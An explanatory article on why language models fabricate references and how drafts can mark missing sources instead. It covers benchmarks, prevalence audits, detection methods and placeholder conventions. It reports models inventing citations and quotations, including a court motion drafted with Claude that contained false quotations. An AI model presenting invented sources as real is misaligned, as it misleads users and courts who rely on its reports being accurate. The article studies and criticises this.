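# Marked citation gaps in text drafted by language models, as an alternative to refusing or inventing sources

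## Why language models invent references, and the three ways to respond

Marked citation gaps are notes that a language model leaves in a draft to show that a claim still lacks a source, or that nobody has checked the source yet. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, often cite works that do not exist, a well-known fault that these notes are meant to address. A model without a real source for a claim can invent one, decline the task, or write the text and mark where the source should go.

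Suppose a lecturer asks a chatbot for one paragraph, with five references, on the mistakes beginners make when learning to program. The chatbot has no search tool, so it relies on what the model learned in training.

A language model asked for a paragraph with five references may supply all five, some of them invented. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027) reproduces two references of this kind from a 2025 paper at a computing-education venue. One lists a study called *Novice Programming Mistakes*, by Andrew Luxton-Reilly and unnamed co-authors, on pages 36 to 42 of the 2020 proceedings of the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, a large conference on teaching computer science. No article in those proceedings begins on page 36, and Denny and colleagues found no work with that title. Luxton-Reilly is a real person and one of Denny's co-authors. The other reference gives the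 title of a real paper, *Conversing with Copilot*, with the wrong year and three authors who did not write it.

The chatbot may instead reply that it cannot give reliable references and stop there. This avoids false sources but leaves the lecturer without a paragraph to work with.

Or the model may write the paragraph, cite the two papers it can recall, and mark three places where a source is needed. One sentence might read, "Missing brackets and semicolons cause many first compilation failures [source needed: a study of compiler logs from an introductory course]." The mark is a placeholder, a visible sign in a draft that a source is missing or still unchecked. The lecturer gets a usable text and three sources to look up.

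A fabricated citation refers to a work, case or statute that does not exist, or has details that do not all belong to one real source. Both references above are fabricated, since no paper has the title *Conversing with Copilot* and those three authors. An unsupporting citation refers to a real source that does not say what the text cites it for. A catalogue search can reveal a fabricated citation, but finding an unsupporting one requires reading the source. In closed-book generation, a model writes from what it learned in training, without search or a database, as the lecturer's chatbot does.

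### How a complete reference arises without a record behind it

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, selects one, adds it to the text and starts again. If c stands for the request and the text already written, the probability of a reference made up of the tokens x₁ to xₙ is

P(x₁, …, xₙ | c) = P(x₁ | c) · P(x₂ | c, x₁) · … · P(xₙ | c, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

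Each factor measures how well a token fits the text before it, not whether the finished string matches an entry in a library catalogue.

In the lecturer's case, a paragraph about novice programmers might make surnames common in that field likely in the author position. A surname and a year then make title words such as "novice", "programming" and "replication" likely. The conference name follows almost automatically, because hundreds of real references in the field contain it, and a page range comes next. Each step is plausible given the one before, so the result has the form of a reference even if nobody wrote the paper. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same process for machine learning, where a model joins a famous surname such as Vaswani to a famous conference such as NeurIPS and fills in the field's usual vocabulary. Legal references are at least as easy to imitate.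 Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who collects court cases involving invented material, points out in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) that legal citations always follow the same format, so a model can fill in the template.

The same process produces correct references. When a reference appeared very many times in the training text, the right continuation has nearly all the probability at each step, and the model reproduces it. When a paper appeared only a handful of times, the probability is spread over many continuations that fit about equally well. Xu and colleagues found some evidence of this. They gave models the same request repeatedly and computed a stability score, which is one minus the ratio of different titles to total citations. A score near one means that the same titles keep returning. GPT-5's real references scored 0.51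 and its invented ones 0.04, while DeepSeek's model scored 0.58 and 0.23. The real papers that returned most often were famous ones, such as those that introduced NeRF in computer graphics and U-Net in image analysis. Of the citations dated 2000, 27.61% were invented, compared with 98.75% of those dated 2025. Recent papers have had little time to accumulate mentions, and many appeared after the models' training data ended.

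A language model can produce a placeholder the same way it produces a reference, as a sequence of tokens. But it learns the pattern from published reference lists, which almost never contain blanks, so a blank is unlikely from the start. Training that rewards attempting an answer over admitting ignorance can make it even less likely.

### How often models invent references from memory

How often a model invents references depends heavily on the model and on what it has to cite. Xu and colleagues tested 13 models released between December 2024 and September 2025 in their benchmark, GhostCite. For each of 40 fields of computer science, they named a representative paper and asked for 10, 20 or 30 related references at a time. They requested 375,440 citations and received 331,809 that their software could read. The software then searched for each title in DBLP (an index of computer science publications),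 Google Scholar and the open web, and classed a citation as invalid if it found no close enough match.

Of the citations, 50.29% failed that test. DeepSeek's model had the lowest rate, 14.23%, and Tencent's Hunyuan the highest, 94.93%. The rate was 21.84% for Claude Sonnet 4, 50.92% for GPT-5 and 59.47% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also varied widely by field. Averaged over the models, it was 28.80% in computational linguistics and 80.19% in research on digital libraries. Even DeepSeek's model invented 52.5% of its references in the category of "other" computer science, compared with 2.6% in computer vision. When Xu and colleagues checked samples by hand, all 400 citations that the software had accepted were real, and 392 of 400 that it had rejected were invalid.

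These rates probably understate the share of fabricated citations, because the software compared only titles. A reference with a real title and the wrong authors, like the one to *Conversing with Copilot*, would pass as valid. Half of the runs had online search switched on, but the average rate was similar with search (54.78%) and without it (52.65%). Xu and colleagues caution that the switch belonged to a third-party service and may not have activated each vendor's own search tools, so the comparison is weak evidence of what working search achieves.

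In GhostCite, Xu and colleagues told each model to return exactly the number of references requested, with no explanation or apology, and did not allow an empty list. A model that could recall only six suitable papers when asked for ten was not allowed to report the shortfall. GhostCite therefore measures how often models invent references when marking a gap would break the instructions. Xu and colleagues call their rates a controlled baseline and warn against reading them as an estimate of real-world prevalence. They also recommend that citation tools return a "not found" signal when they cannot locate a source, but they did not test one.

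Newer models have done far better at citing a different kind of source, statutes. In *NitiBench+*, Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) tested 33 models on questions drawn from Thai court decisions, with results as of 13 November 2026. In the closed-book part, the model received only the question and the date of the decision, so it had to cite statute sections from memory. They checked the cited sections against a collection of 106,041 sections from 5,912 laws and excluded any citation they could not check this way, such as one to a ministerial regulation.

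Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections and invented none of them. Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of the 4,940 it cited, and Gemini 4 Argon one of 3,692. Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, a small open model from Nvidia, invented 53.0% of the sections it cited. GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal, which its developer trained further on legal material, invented 11.1%, compared with 14.9% for the model it started from.

The models' age explains part of the contrast with GhostCite. The newest models in the two studies were released more than a year apart, and the leading developers' models improved a good deal in that time. But age cannot explain all of it, because some open models in NitiBench+ still invent a quarter to a half of the sections they cite.

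The type of source probably matters as much. Statutes form a closed, numbered set. A citation to one requires the name of a law and a section number, and a wrong number in a long code will often match a section that exists. The errors in NitiBench+ fit this reading. Of 19,815 invented citations across all the models, 16,209 named a law that is not in the Thai statute book, and only 3,606 attached a non-existent section to a real law. The scientific literature, by contrast, grows every day, and a correct reference to a paper requires a title, authors, a venue and a year that all belong to the same record.

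The two studies also gave models different instructions. Models in NitiBench+ could choose how many sections to cite, and a model that cited none for a question added nothing to its count of inventions. Claude Fable 5.1 cited about twelve sections for each of the 500 cases, so its zero did not come from citing nothing. Weaker models may have invented fewer sections because they could cite less. Neither study separates these causes, and neither tests the models of late 2026 on scientific papers, so the zero for Thai statutes is only weak evidence about the lecturer's five references.

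Even when nearly all the sections a model cites exist, some may be the wrong ones. Akarajaradwong and colleagues compared the cited sections with those the court had relied on, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and equals one when the two sets are identical. From memory, the best model scored about 0.60. Some of the extra sections may be relevant law that the court did not need, so the score doesn't show how many citations fail to support the text.

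### Invented references in papers and court filings

Invented references are much less common in finished documents than in raw model output, because people write or check most references themselves and many now use models with search. In the broadest count, *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host preprints and working papers, and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

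Some genuine references fail a database search because of spelling errors or gaps in the index. Zhao and colleagues therefore took the failure rate before the spread of language models as a baseline and attributed only the later excess to invention. By August 2025 this excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. Assuming the trend held until December, they estimate 146,932 invented references in these four collections in 2025. This is a statistical estimate for the papers as a whole and does not identify which references were invented. Zhao and colleagues consider it conservative, partly because they too looked only for titles that do not exist.

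They also found that the invented references were mostly spread thinly across many papers, not concentrated in a few with largely machine-made bibliographies. The share of arXiv papers in which up to a tenth of the references failed the search grew by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half failed grew by only 0.1 points. Zhao and colleagues suggest that authors accept a mixture of real and invented suggestions from a model without fully checking them. Readers cannot tell from such a paper which references are invented. Later safeguards catch only some of the errors. An estimated 78.8% of the non-existent references pass arXiv's moderation, and 85.3% of those Zhao and colleagues traced from bioRxiv preprints survived into the journal version.

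Smaller studies, in which people inspected individual references, had similar results. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined all 17,842 papers from three leading conferences on language technology (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) in 2024 and 2025. They found at least one non-existent reference in 295 papers, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. They regard this as a lower bound because they inspected by hand only the references that an automatic search had failed to match. Xu and colleagues found invalid references in 604 of 56,381 papers at conferences on machine learning and computer security. The share of affected papers rose from an average of 0.89% in 2020–2024 to 1.61% in 2025. In computing education, Denny and colleagues confirmed 3 invented references in the 2025 proceedings of the SIGCSE Technical Symposium and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

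The share of references with errors is easy to confuse with the share of papers that contain them. The median paper in Sakai and colleagues' collection has 39 references, so errors in well under one per cent of references can affect a much larger share of papers.

Language models are not responsible for every bad reference. Xu and colleagues found the same wrong title for AugMix, a real paper on image classification, in 16 conference papers. The error probably began with the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference submissions, and authors may then have copied it from one another. For similar reasons, Sakai and colleagues warn that a non-existent reference does not prove that a machine wrote it or that the author meant to deceive. The sharp rise after 2023 is harder to explain without language models. Zhao and colleagues found more invented references in subfields and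 papers whose abstracts showed stronger statistical signs of machine writing, although this correlation cannot show where any single reference came from.

Courts provide a second record. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports that Charlotin's database had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. The quarterly count fell from 462 cases in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by that date. Charlotin credits better models and tools for most of the decline. He also considers the total modest.

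The falling count in Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is consistent with the low rates of the best models in NitiBench+, but changes in what courts notice or choose to write about could also affect it. The database records legal decisions in cases where generative AI produced invented content, typically false citations. It does not attempt to track all false citations or all use of AI in court, so an invented case that neither the judge nor the other side notices will not appear.

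Only about half of the errors in these filings are fabricated citations. LawDistrict, an online provider of legal forms, classified 3,609 errors, and Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) gives the breakdown: 53% were citations of cases that do not exist, 26% misrepresented real cases, and 20% were false quotations. Many of the errors in the last two groups cite real cases that do not support the claim, so a search for the case name would not reveal them. The figures are a rough guide, since they come from a company's own analysis, reported by a trade publication.

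A Louisiana case from May 2026 shows how such errors reach a judge. The Straits Times reports that a lawyer used Claude to write a motion, and his law clerk found invented quotations in the first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reviewing it. Judge Jerry Edwards Jr. then found seven quotations that either did not appear in the cited rulings or misrepresented them. He fined the lawyer US$1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course.

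None of these studies tests drafts with marked gaps. They measure how often models invent references, which marked gaps are meant to prevent, and how often those references get past the checks that authors, reviewers and courts already make.

### Users who want real sources and users who want forgeries

The Louisiana lawyer believed that Claude's output was accurate. He wanted real authority for his argument, just as the lecturer wants real papers, and for both of them an invented reference is a failure of the tool. A placeholder suits such users because it shows them where the work is unfinished.

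Some users may want invented references. A student who has to cite ten sources but has read only four could ask for six convincing fakes to hand in as real. Inventing them would fulfil the request but deceive the teacher. A marked gap wouldn't help this student, who needs the bibliography to look complete. The model can decline to invent the six references and still help find real ones. A novelist who needs a bibliography for a fictional scholar is in a different position, because readers of a novel don't take its references for real ones.

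The prevalence studies cannot show how common requests like the student's are, because a forged reference looks the same on the page as one accepted carelessly. The thin spread that Zhao and colleagues observed fits carelessness better than bulk forgery, but a student who forges six references among thirty would also be hard to detect in their data.

The wording of a request does not always reveal its purpose. Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for "realistic and credible references", a phrase that a forger could also use. A user who simply asks for five references usually means real ones. If a model can supply only two, and can tell which two it knows, it serves that user by giving those two and marking three gaps.

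## How a model can tell which references it does not know

Before a model can mark a gap, it needs a way to tell the references it remembers from those it is making up. Most of the available signals involve having the model answer again, since remembered references tend to stay the same while made-up ones vary. Looking references up in a database is more reliable, but these signals work without one.

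Studies of the signals measure how well they distinguish real references from false ones. Marking citation gaps depends on this step, but none of the studies has a model use the result to leave placeholders in a draft.

### Asking the model about its own reference

In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 and three sizes of Meta's Llama 2. They drew 200 topics from a standard classification of computer science and asked each model for the titles of five existing works on each topic. They then searched for every title on Bing and counted it as false if the search returned nothing. Four computer scientists labelled a sample of 100 titles by hand, and each agreed with Bing on at least 99. By the Bing measure, 46.8% of GPT-4's titles and 59.6% of ChatGPT's were false.

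The direct question is whether the work exists. Agrawal and colleagues asked the model this ten times, with settings that let the answer vary, and scored the reference by the share of answers containing "yes". They tried three wordings: a plain question, one that mentioned that a language model had produced the reference, and one that added other references for comparison. Chatbots can lean towards "yes" or "no" depending on the wording. They may also answer "yes" to a title that only sounds plausible, such as a survey of a topic nobody has surveyed.

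The indirect question asks who wrote the work rather than whether it exists. The model answers in three separate sessions, then estimates the percentage overlap between each pair of author lists. The average overlap is the score, and an answer without an author list counts as zero. The idea comes from police interviews, in which detectives question witnesses separately and ask them to describe what they saw. Invented accounts are more likely to differ on an open question than on a yes-or-no one. In an example from the paper, a model confirms that *Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey* exists, but names Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai as its authors in one session and Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff in another.

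Agrawal and colleagues compared the methods by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen real title scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect test 1. For GPT-4, the best direct question reached 0.887 and the indirect question 0.878, so asking about authors did not help. For ChatGPT and the largest Llama model, the indirect question did better than any of the direct ones. Averaging both kinds of score gave the best result for every model. Neither kind worked well for GPT-3 or the two smaller Llama models. These models are now old, so the ranking of the two questions may not hold for current ones.

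The indirect question can give real works low scores and invented ones high scores. A model may remember a real work's title but not its authors. GPT-4 scored only 0.08 on the real paper *Deep Learning for Computer Vision: A Brief Review*. An invented title may also resemble a famous one. GPT-4 invented *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and named Hillier and Lieberman as its authors all three times, because they wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*.

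Running all of Agrawal and colleagues' methods on GPT-4's 1,000 titles cost about $74 at May 2023 prices. They call the methods "impractically expensive", but at that rate, checking a paragraph with five references would cost about 37 cents.

### Agreement across repeated answers and across models

Repeating the whole request, as Xu and colleagues did for their stability scores, is simpler than questioning the model about each reference. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) based two filters on agreement between the repeated answers. He asked ten models for papers on topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and artificial intelligence, and repeated each request three times. He then looked for the references in the scholarly databases Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar.

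The repetition filter keeps a reference if it appears in at least two of the same model's three answers. Of the references that passed, 88.9% matched a real record, compared with 28.6% of those that appeared only once. The consensus filter compares answers from different models. Of the titles that appeared in only one model's answers, 16.5% matched a real record. The rate was 87.4% for titles from two models and 95.6% for titles from three or more.

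Naser does not report what share of the real references each filter discards, but his figures show that the loss is considerable. More than a quarter of the references that the repetition filter discards are real. For the consensus filter, the overlap between models gives a rough estimate of the loss. For each pair of models, Naser divided the number of titles that both named by the number that at least one named, and most pairs scored between 0.15 and 0.25. A score of 0.2 means that two lists of equal length share a third of their titles. If half of one list is real, keeping only the titles that the second model also named would therefore remove at least a third of the real references. Accepting agreement from any of several models would remove fewer.

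Agreement is also weaker evidence when the models are closely related, so two models from different developers make a better check. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano had an overlap of 0.54, far above the usual range, and Naser suggests that shared training may explain it.

The filters probably discard more references to real papers than Naser's percentages suggest, because his matching was strict, although some of these references have wrong details. Of the references he counted as false, 58.3% were near matches. When a model with web search checked 75 near matches, it judged 71 to be genuine papers.

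The other problem is that the overall rate of false references, 41.7%, is lower than both the rate for prompts asking for foundational papers (55.0%) and the rate for prompts asking for recent ones (74.1%). This may be because the total includes a separate set of prompts, in which the models chose papers from a supplied list. Models choosing from the same list would agree on real titles, so if the agreement figures include those answers, they overstate how well agreement identifies real references when models cite from memory. Naser also left out the largest models and those built for extended reasoning, so the filters remain untested on the models that invent the fewest references.

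Some signals can be found in a single answer. Naser trained a classifier on the text of the references alone, using features such as the number of authors and the length of the journal name. It reached an AUC of 0.876, and an average of 0.834 on models left out of its training data. False references had fewer authors on average, and only 5% contained "et al.", compared with 22% of real ones. Because the classifier relies on the form of a reference, a false one with a long author list could easily pass.

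Developers can also train probes, small classifiers that detect hallucinated passages from a model's internal states. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2024) found that such probes matched or beat an expert annotator on two of three text-generation tasks. None of the tasks involved bibliographic references. Users of commercial chatbots cannot apply this method because they do not have access to the model's internal states.

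### Citation counts and recall

Models recall a reference better when it appears often in their training text, and citation counts roughly measure how often it appears. To measure how closely recall follows citation counts, Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics and checked the 100 records by hand against Google Scholar. Only 15 were completely correct, 68 matched a real paper but had some wrong details, and 17 matched nothing.

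For the records that matched a real paper, Niimi computed how similar the generated text was to the true record. Similarity rose with the logarithm of the citation count, with a correlation of 0.75. He then fitted a curve to the rescaled similarity s of a paper with c citations:

s(c) = 1 / (1 + exp(2.360 − 0.523 · ln c)).

The curve reaches its midpoint at roughly 90 citations (ln c = 2.360 / 0.523, or about 4.51). Niimi treats this as the point where the model starts to shift from composing references to recalling them. He places near-verbatim recall above 1,248 citations, the lowest count among the almost perfect records.

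These thresholds are only rough guides because they are based on 81 papers, one model and one discipline. They describe how accurately the model reproduces real papers, not the probability that a reference is false. References above the upper threshold can still be wrong. GPT-4.1 gave the wrong co-authors, year and journal for a paper on "switch transformers" with 3,143 citations, and it made errors in a record with 12,218 citations.

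A model working from memory can't look up a paper's citation count, and an invented paper doesn't have one. Citation counts are more useful as a guide to which claims are likely to have a source the model can recall. In the lecturer's paragraph, the model is more likely to recall a landmark study of novice programmers than a recent analysis of compiler logs from one course. Consistent with this, all ten of Naser's models invented more references when asked for recent papers than for foundational ones.

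Recall also varies within a single reference. Niimi found that titles and first authors became reliable at lower citation counts than other details. Co-authors and journal names began to improve only at about 1,000 citations, and the accuracy of the year was almost unrelated to the count. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), summarising earlier work on references to real papers, reports that the title is the most accurate field and the DOI, a document's permanent identifier, is the least. Even models with web search replace unfamiliar details with more likely ones. Szeider (2026), in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, describes a Claude model that changed the author name Ma'mon Abu Hammad to Manal Abu Hammad.

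A model could therefore give a title and first author as a possible source and leave out the year, pages and DOI. Niimi's prompt came close to this by telling GPT-4.1 to leave a field empty if it was unsure, but 85 of the 100 records still contained errors.

### Stated confidence

A model can also attach a number to each reference, such as "80% sure". The number is calibrated if about 80% of the references with that label are real. To measure calibration, researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its share of correct answers. The expected calibration error is the average difference, weighted by the size of each bin:

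ECE = Σ (nᵦ / N) · |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|,

where nᵦ is the number of answers in bin b and N the total.

The closest test of such scores is in *Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). They had models support their answers with "internal references" and state a confidence for each. These references were short passages recited from memory, such as a sentence about a singer's album, so the results are only indirect evidence about references to papers. A passage counted as correct only if all its facts were right. The calibration error ranged from about 0.09 to 0.30, depending on the model and method.

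Shen and colleagues also trained Llama models to state better confidence scores. For each training question, they sampled several passages from the model and used the share containing the right answer as the target confidence. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the error fell from 0.17–0.20 with a plain prompt to 0.10–0.11 after training. Most of this gain was possible without training, since a prompt with two worked examples lowered the error to 0.12 or 0.13.

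A model's stated confidence can be almost useless. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with three to nine billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. The spread of their token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones better.

Recalibration can correct a model's confidence scores afterwards. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) describes a correction, fitted on questions with known answers, that cut the calibration error on a set of factual questions from 0.618 to 0.029. But scores with a low calibration error may still not distinguish real references from invented ones. If half of a model's references are real and it gives each a 50% chance of being real, the calibration error is zero even though every score is the same. Recalibration cannot help there, because references with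 the same original score also get the same new score.

More reasoning before the answer may improve the scores. *Read Your Own Mind* (2025) cites work in which models that reason longer state better-calibrated confidence, though this stated confidence still does worse than measures based on how much sampled answers differ in meaning. It is unclear whether this carries over to references, since Xu and colleagues found that asking models to reason step by step had no consistent effect on how many references they invented.

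Telling a model to rely on its confidence is also not enough. Naser's prompt included the sentence "Only cite papers you are confident exist", but the overall rates of false references for the models he tested still ranged from 11.4% to 56.8%. The same prompt asked for at least eight papers, which may have worked against the instruction. How confident a model should be before it cites depends on how harmful a wrong reference is compared with a gap.

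### Twenty references through an agreement filter

Agrawal and colleagues published the indirect-question scores for 60 of GPT-4's titles, 30 that Bing found and 30 that it did not. A filter with a cut-off of 0.5 would have passed 21 of the 30 real titles (70%) and 3 of the 30 false ones (10%).

Suppose a model has produced twenty references from memory, ten real and ten false. This is close to GPT-4's rate in the study. At the same pass rates, the filter sorts them as follows:

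| | Pass: kept as candidates | Fail: replaced by gaps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| False | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Total | 8 | 12 | 20 |

The eight references that pass become unverified candidates, which the draft names but labels as not yet checked. The draft replaces the other twelve with placeholders that name no source. This reduces the share of false references from one half to one in eight, but the user has to search for three sources that the model had named correctly. Nothing shows which of the eight is false, so all eight need the label.

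A stricter cut-off lets fewer false titles through but also rejects more real ones. If the filter required full agreement, 19 of the 30 real titles and 1 of the 30 false ones would pass. With a cut-off of 0.1, 25 real titles and 4 false ones would pass. The lenient setting makes more sense for candidates than for finished citations, because candidates are already labelled as needing a check. These rates are approximate, since there are only 30 titles of each kind.

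The result also depends on the list that enters the filter. If r is the share of real references in that list, the share among the candidates is

0.7r / (0.7r + 0.1(1 − r)).

Filtering by agreement produces a reliable list only if the model's references are fairly good to begin with. In GhostCite, about 86% of the references from DeepSeek's model were real, and the filter would raise that to 98%. Only about 5% of those from Tencent's Hunyuan were real, and the filter would raise that to about 27%. The true result for a model like Hunyuan would probably be worse, since self-questioning worked poorly on the weaker models that Agrawal and colleagues tested.

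### Errors that pass the filters

These signals all concern the reference, and none is a support check, in which someone compares the claim with the source. A model might recall the real paper *Conversing with Copilot* perfectly, name it in every answer and state high confidence, but cite it for a claim about missing semicolons that the paper never makes. This unsupporting citation would pass every filter. Such errors are common even when a system retrieves its sources from the web. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2023 audit of AI search engines in which the citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences.

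Filtering by agreement may make this problem worse, because it favours famous works. The real references in Naser's study had a median of roughly 360 to 1,130 citations, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for typical papers in the same fields. A narrow claim often needs a specialised source, which a filter is likely to discard if the model's memory of it is weak. A well-known paper on the general topic may pass the filter and be cited for a claim it does not address.

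Models can also agree on a reference that does not exist. In Naser's data, no record matched 12.6% of the titles named by two models or 4.4% of those named by three or more. Some of these may be real works that the databases lack or that the strict matching missed. Others may be blends of famous papers. In Niimi's study, GPT-4.1 produced *Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives* with the same author list as a real paper that has 19,612 citations. The model apparently merged two papers by Ian Goodfellow and his co-authors, which have nearly identical titles, with other researchers' surveys on the same subject. Another model trained on similar text could easily do the same.

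Errors in print can have the same effect. Xu and colleagues found a wrong title for AugMix in 16 conference papers. That title could enter the training text of many models, and each might reproduce it. Asking more models would then make the false title seem more likely to be correct.

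## How the missing source is marked in the text

After sorting the references, the model still has to show the result in the draft, because the reader sees only what it types. In the example of twenty references, eight became candidates and twelve became gaps. The wording of each mark determines what the reader learns about the missing source and whether anyone can find the place again.

Most of the evidence on wording comes from instruction files, in which developers tell a model how to do a task. These files address the practice directly, but they show only what their writers intended, not how often models comply or what readers do with the marks.

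### One claim marked in five ways

The lecturer's paragraph contains the claim that missing brackets and semicolons cause many first compilation failures. Suppose the model has no checked source for it. The shortest mark is a bare gap, a placeholder that names no source:

> Beginners often struggle with syntax before they struggle with logic. Missing brackets and semicolons cause many first compilation failures [source needed].

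A hurried reader who sees the marker may assume that the claim is true and only the reference is missing. But when a model writes without consulting sources, the claim itself comes from the model's memory and may be wrong.

A described gap also names no source, but it says what kind of source the claim needs or how to search for it:

> Beginners often struggle with syntax before logic. Missing brackets and semicolons cause many first compilation failures [source needed: counts of error types in compiler logs from a first programming course].

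From the description in the placeholder, the lecturer knows what to look for and that a textbook author's opinion would not be enough. The model can write this description from the claim alone, without remembering any paper. The description should include only what follows from the claim. A request for "the 2019 study of 2,000 students" would bring back the invented details that the placeholder was meant to avoid.

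The model can instead put an unverified candidate beside the claim. The candidate in this example is made up:

> Beginners often struggle with syntax before logic. Missing brackets and semicolons cause many first compilation failures [from memory, not checked: Smith, 2023, on novice compiler errors].

If the candidate source is real, naming it saves the lecturer a search. But a hurried reader may remember the name and year and forget the label. Anyone who deletes the label while tidying the text leaves "Smith, 2023", which looks like a finished citation.

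A separate list moves the candidates out of the paragraph and gives the status of each:

> Beginners often struggle with syntax before logic. Missing brackets and semicolons cause many first compilation failures (source 3).
>
> *Sources to check.* Source 3: Smith, 2023, on novice compiler errors. I recalled this source from memory, and a title search in DBLP found no match.

The list has room for details that would clutter a sentence, such as which database the model searched and what it found. But it is separate from the claim, so if the lecturer copies the paragraph into a handout without the list, "source 3" looks like an ordinary reference number.

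The last form is one general warning for the whole document:

> *This text was written with AI. References may contain errors and should be checked.*
>
> Beginners often struggle with syntax before logic. Missing brackets and semicolons cause many first compilation failures (Smith, 2023).

Here the hurried reader sees a normal citation. The warning would be the same whether all five references were real or all five were false, so the lecturer can't use it to decide which to check first. It is particularly unhelpful when a few invented references sit among many real ones, as Zhao and colleagues found in published papers.

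### "Citation needed" and "TK"

Wikipedia editors have marked missing sources with the tag "citation needed" since 2006, long before language models began marking them. An editor types a short code after an unsourced statement, and the page displays the phrase there in square brackets. The statement stays in the article. Clicking the phrase leads to Wikipedia's policy on sources, and any editor can add a reference and remove the tag.

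Tags of this kind also place the article in a maintenance category, so volunteers can find the gaps without reading every page. Because the wording is fixed, researchers can study the tags too. In a doctoral dissertation on Wikipedia's cleanup tags, which include "citation needed", Anderka treated each tag as the definition of one kind of flaw. This made it possible to trace flaws through more than 508 million page revisions, the English Wikipedia's full history from 2001 to 2012.

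Many of the tags stay in place for a long time, but the size of the backlog alone does not show how long. In January 2016, the English Wikipedia had about 350,000 "citation needed" notices. If a backlog stays level, the average wait equals its size divided by the number of tags that editors clear each day. The average wait would be 350 days if editors cleared 1,000 tags a day, and 70 days if they cleared 5,000.

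The campaign's organisers allowed 15 minutes for each reference. At that rate, the backlog would take 87,500 hours and the lecturer's three gaps would take 45 minutes. The 15-minute allowance was a planning figure for librarians, not a measurement, but it gives some idea of how much work a placeholder leaves for the user.

Journalists and editors write "TK", a deliberately misspelled abbreviation of "to come", in place of any missing fact, including a source. A reporter might write "the school has TK pupils" and look up the number later. The letters T and K rarely appear together in English words, so a text search for them finds nearly every gap and little else.

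"Citation needed" is a warning to readers of a published article, while TK is a note for the writer and editor, who should remove it before publication. A placeholder in a model's draft is closer to TK because somebody still has to finish the text. But a reporter who types TK usually knows what is missing. The lecturer did not write the paragraph and has only the mark to go by, so it has to contain more information.

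### Orchestra Research's instructions for writing papers

Some of the most detailed rules for a model's placeholders come from Orchestra Research, which publishes instruction files, called skills, for AI agents that help with research. Its *ML Paper Writing for Top AI & Systems Conferences* explains how Claude should turn a folder of code and results into a conference paper. The file forbids writing reference entries from memory. It gives an error rate of about 40% for AI-generated citations, with no source beside the figure.

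For each reference, the model must check that the source exists and that its details match by searching for the paper, confirming that it appears in at least two databases, and downloading its record using the DOI. Before adding the record to the bibliography, it must also confirm that the paper makes the claim it is cited for. If any step fails, the model marks a placeholder and tells the user.

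In the file, Orchestra Research also tells the model to keep drafting when citations are incomplete, using what it finds and noting the gaps. It thus rejects both inventing sources and refusing to write, on the grounds that scientists are busy and can respond more easily to a full draft than to a series of questions.

The placeholder takes several forms. When the model is unsure whether a paper exists, it writes "[CITATION NEEDED]", as on Wikipedia. It can add a reason inside the brackets, and the example in the file is that it could not verify "Smith et al. 2023". For papers in LaTeX, a typesetting system common in mathematics and computer science, the file supplies a special citation command:

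`\cite{PLACEHOLDER_author2024_verify_this}`

LaTeX uses the word or phrase in curly brackets as a key to find the reference in a separate bibliography file. A comment after the command reminds the user to verify that the citation exists.

The model must also tell the user how many citations it has marked. A longer version of this message includes a list of the candidate citations, in addition to the marks in the text, with the reason each one failed. One sample entry is a paper by Smith and colleagues on reward hacking that the model could not find in Semantic Scholar. Another is a paper by Jones on scaling laws, for which the search found a similar paper with different authors.

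The count is a useful safeguard. If the message gives a count of five placeholders but a search of the draft finds four, one has disappeared or the model miscounted. The reasons are useful too, but they appear only in the message to the user, so a co-author who receives just the draft won't see them.

The AI developer Nous Research installs an expanded version of the file, Orchestra Research's *Research Paper Writing*, by default with its Hermes agent. This version keeps the LaTeX key, the count and the ban on references from memory. A later edition of the original, Orchestra Research's *ML Paper Writing for Top AI Conferences*, also leaves the marking rule unchanged. One directory's entry for the original, *ml-paper-writing* (2026), is dated 23 January 2026 and lists 907 installs. An install does not show that anyone has finished a paper with the instructions, and none of the files includes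 test results on how often models follow them.

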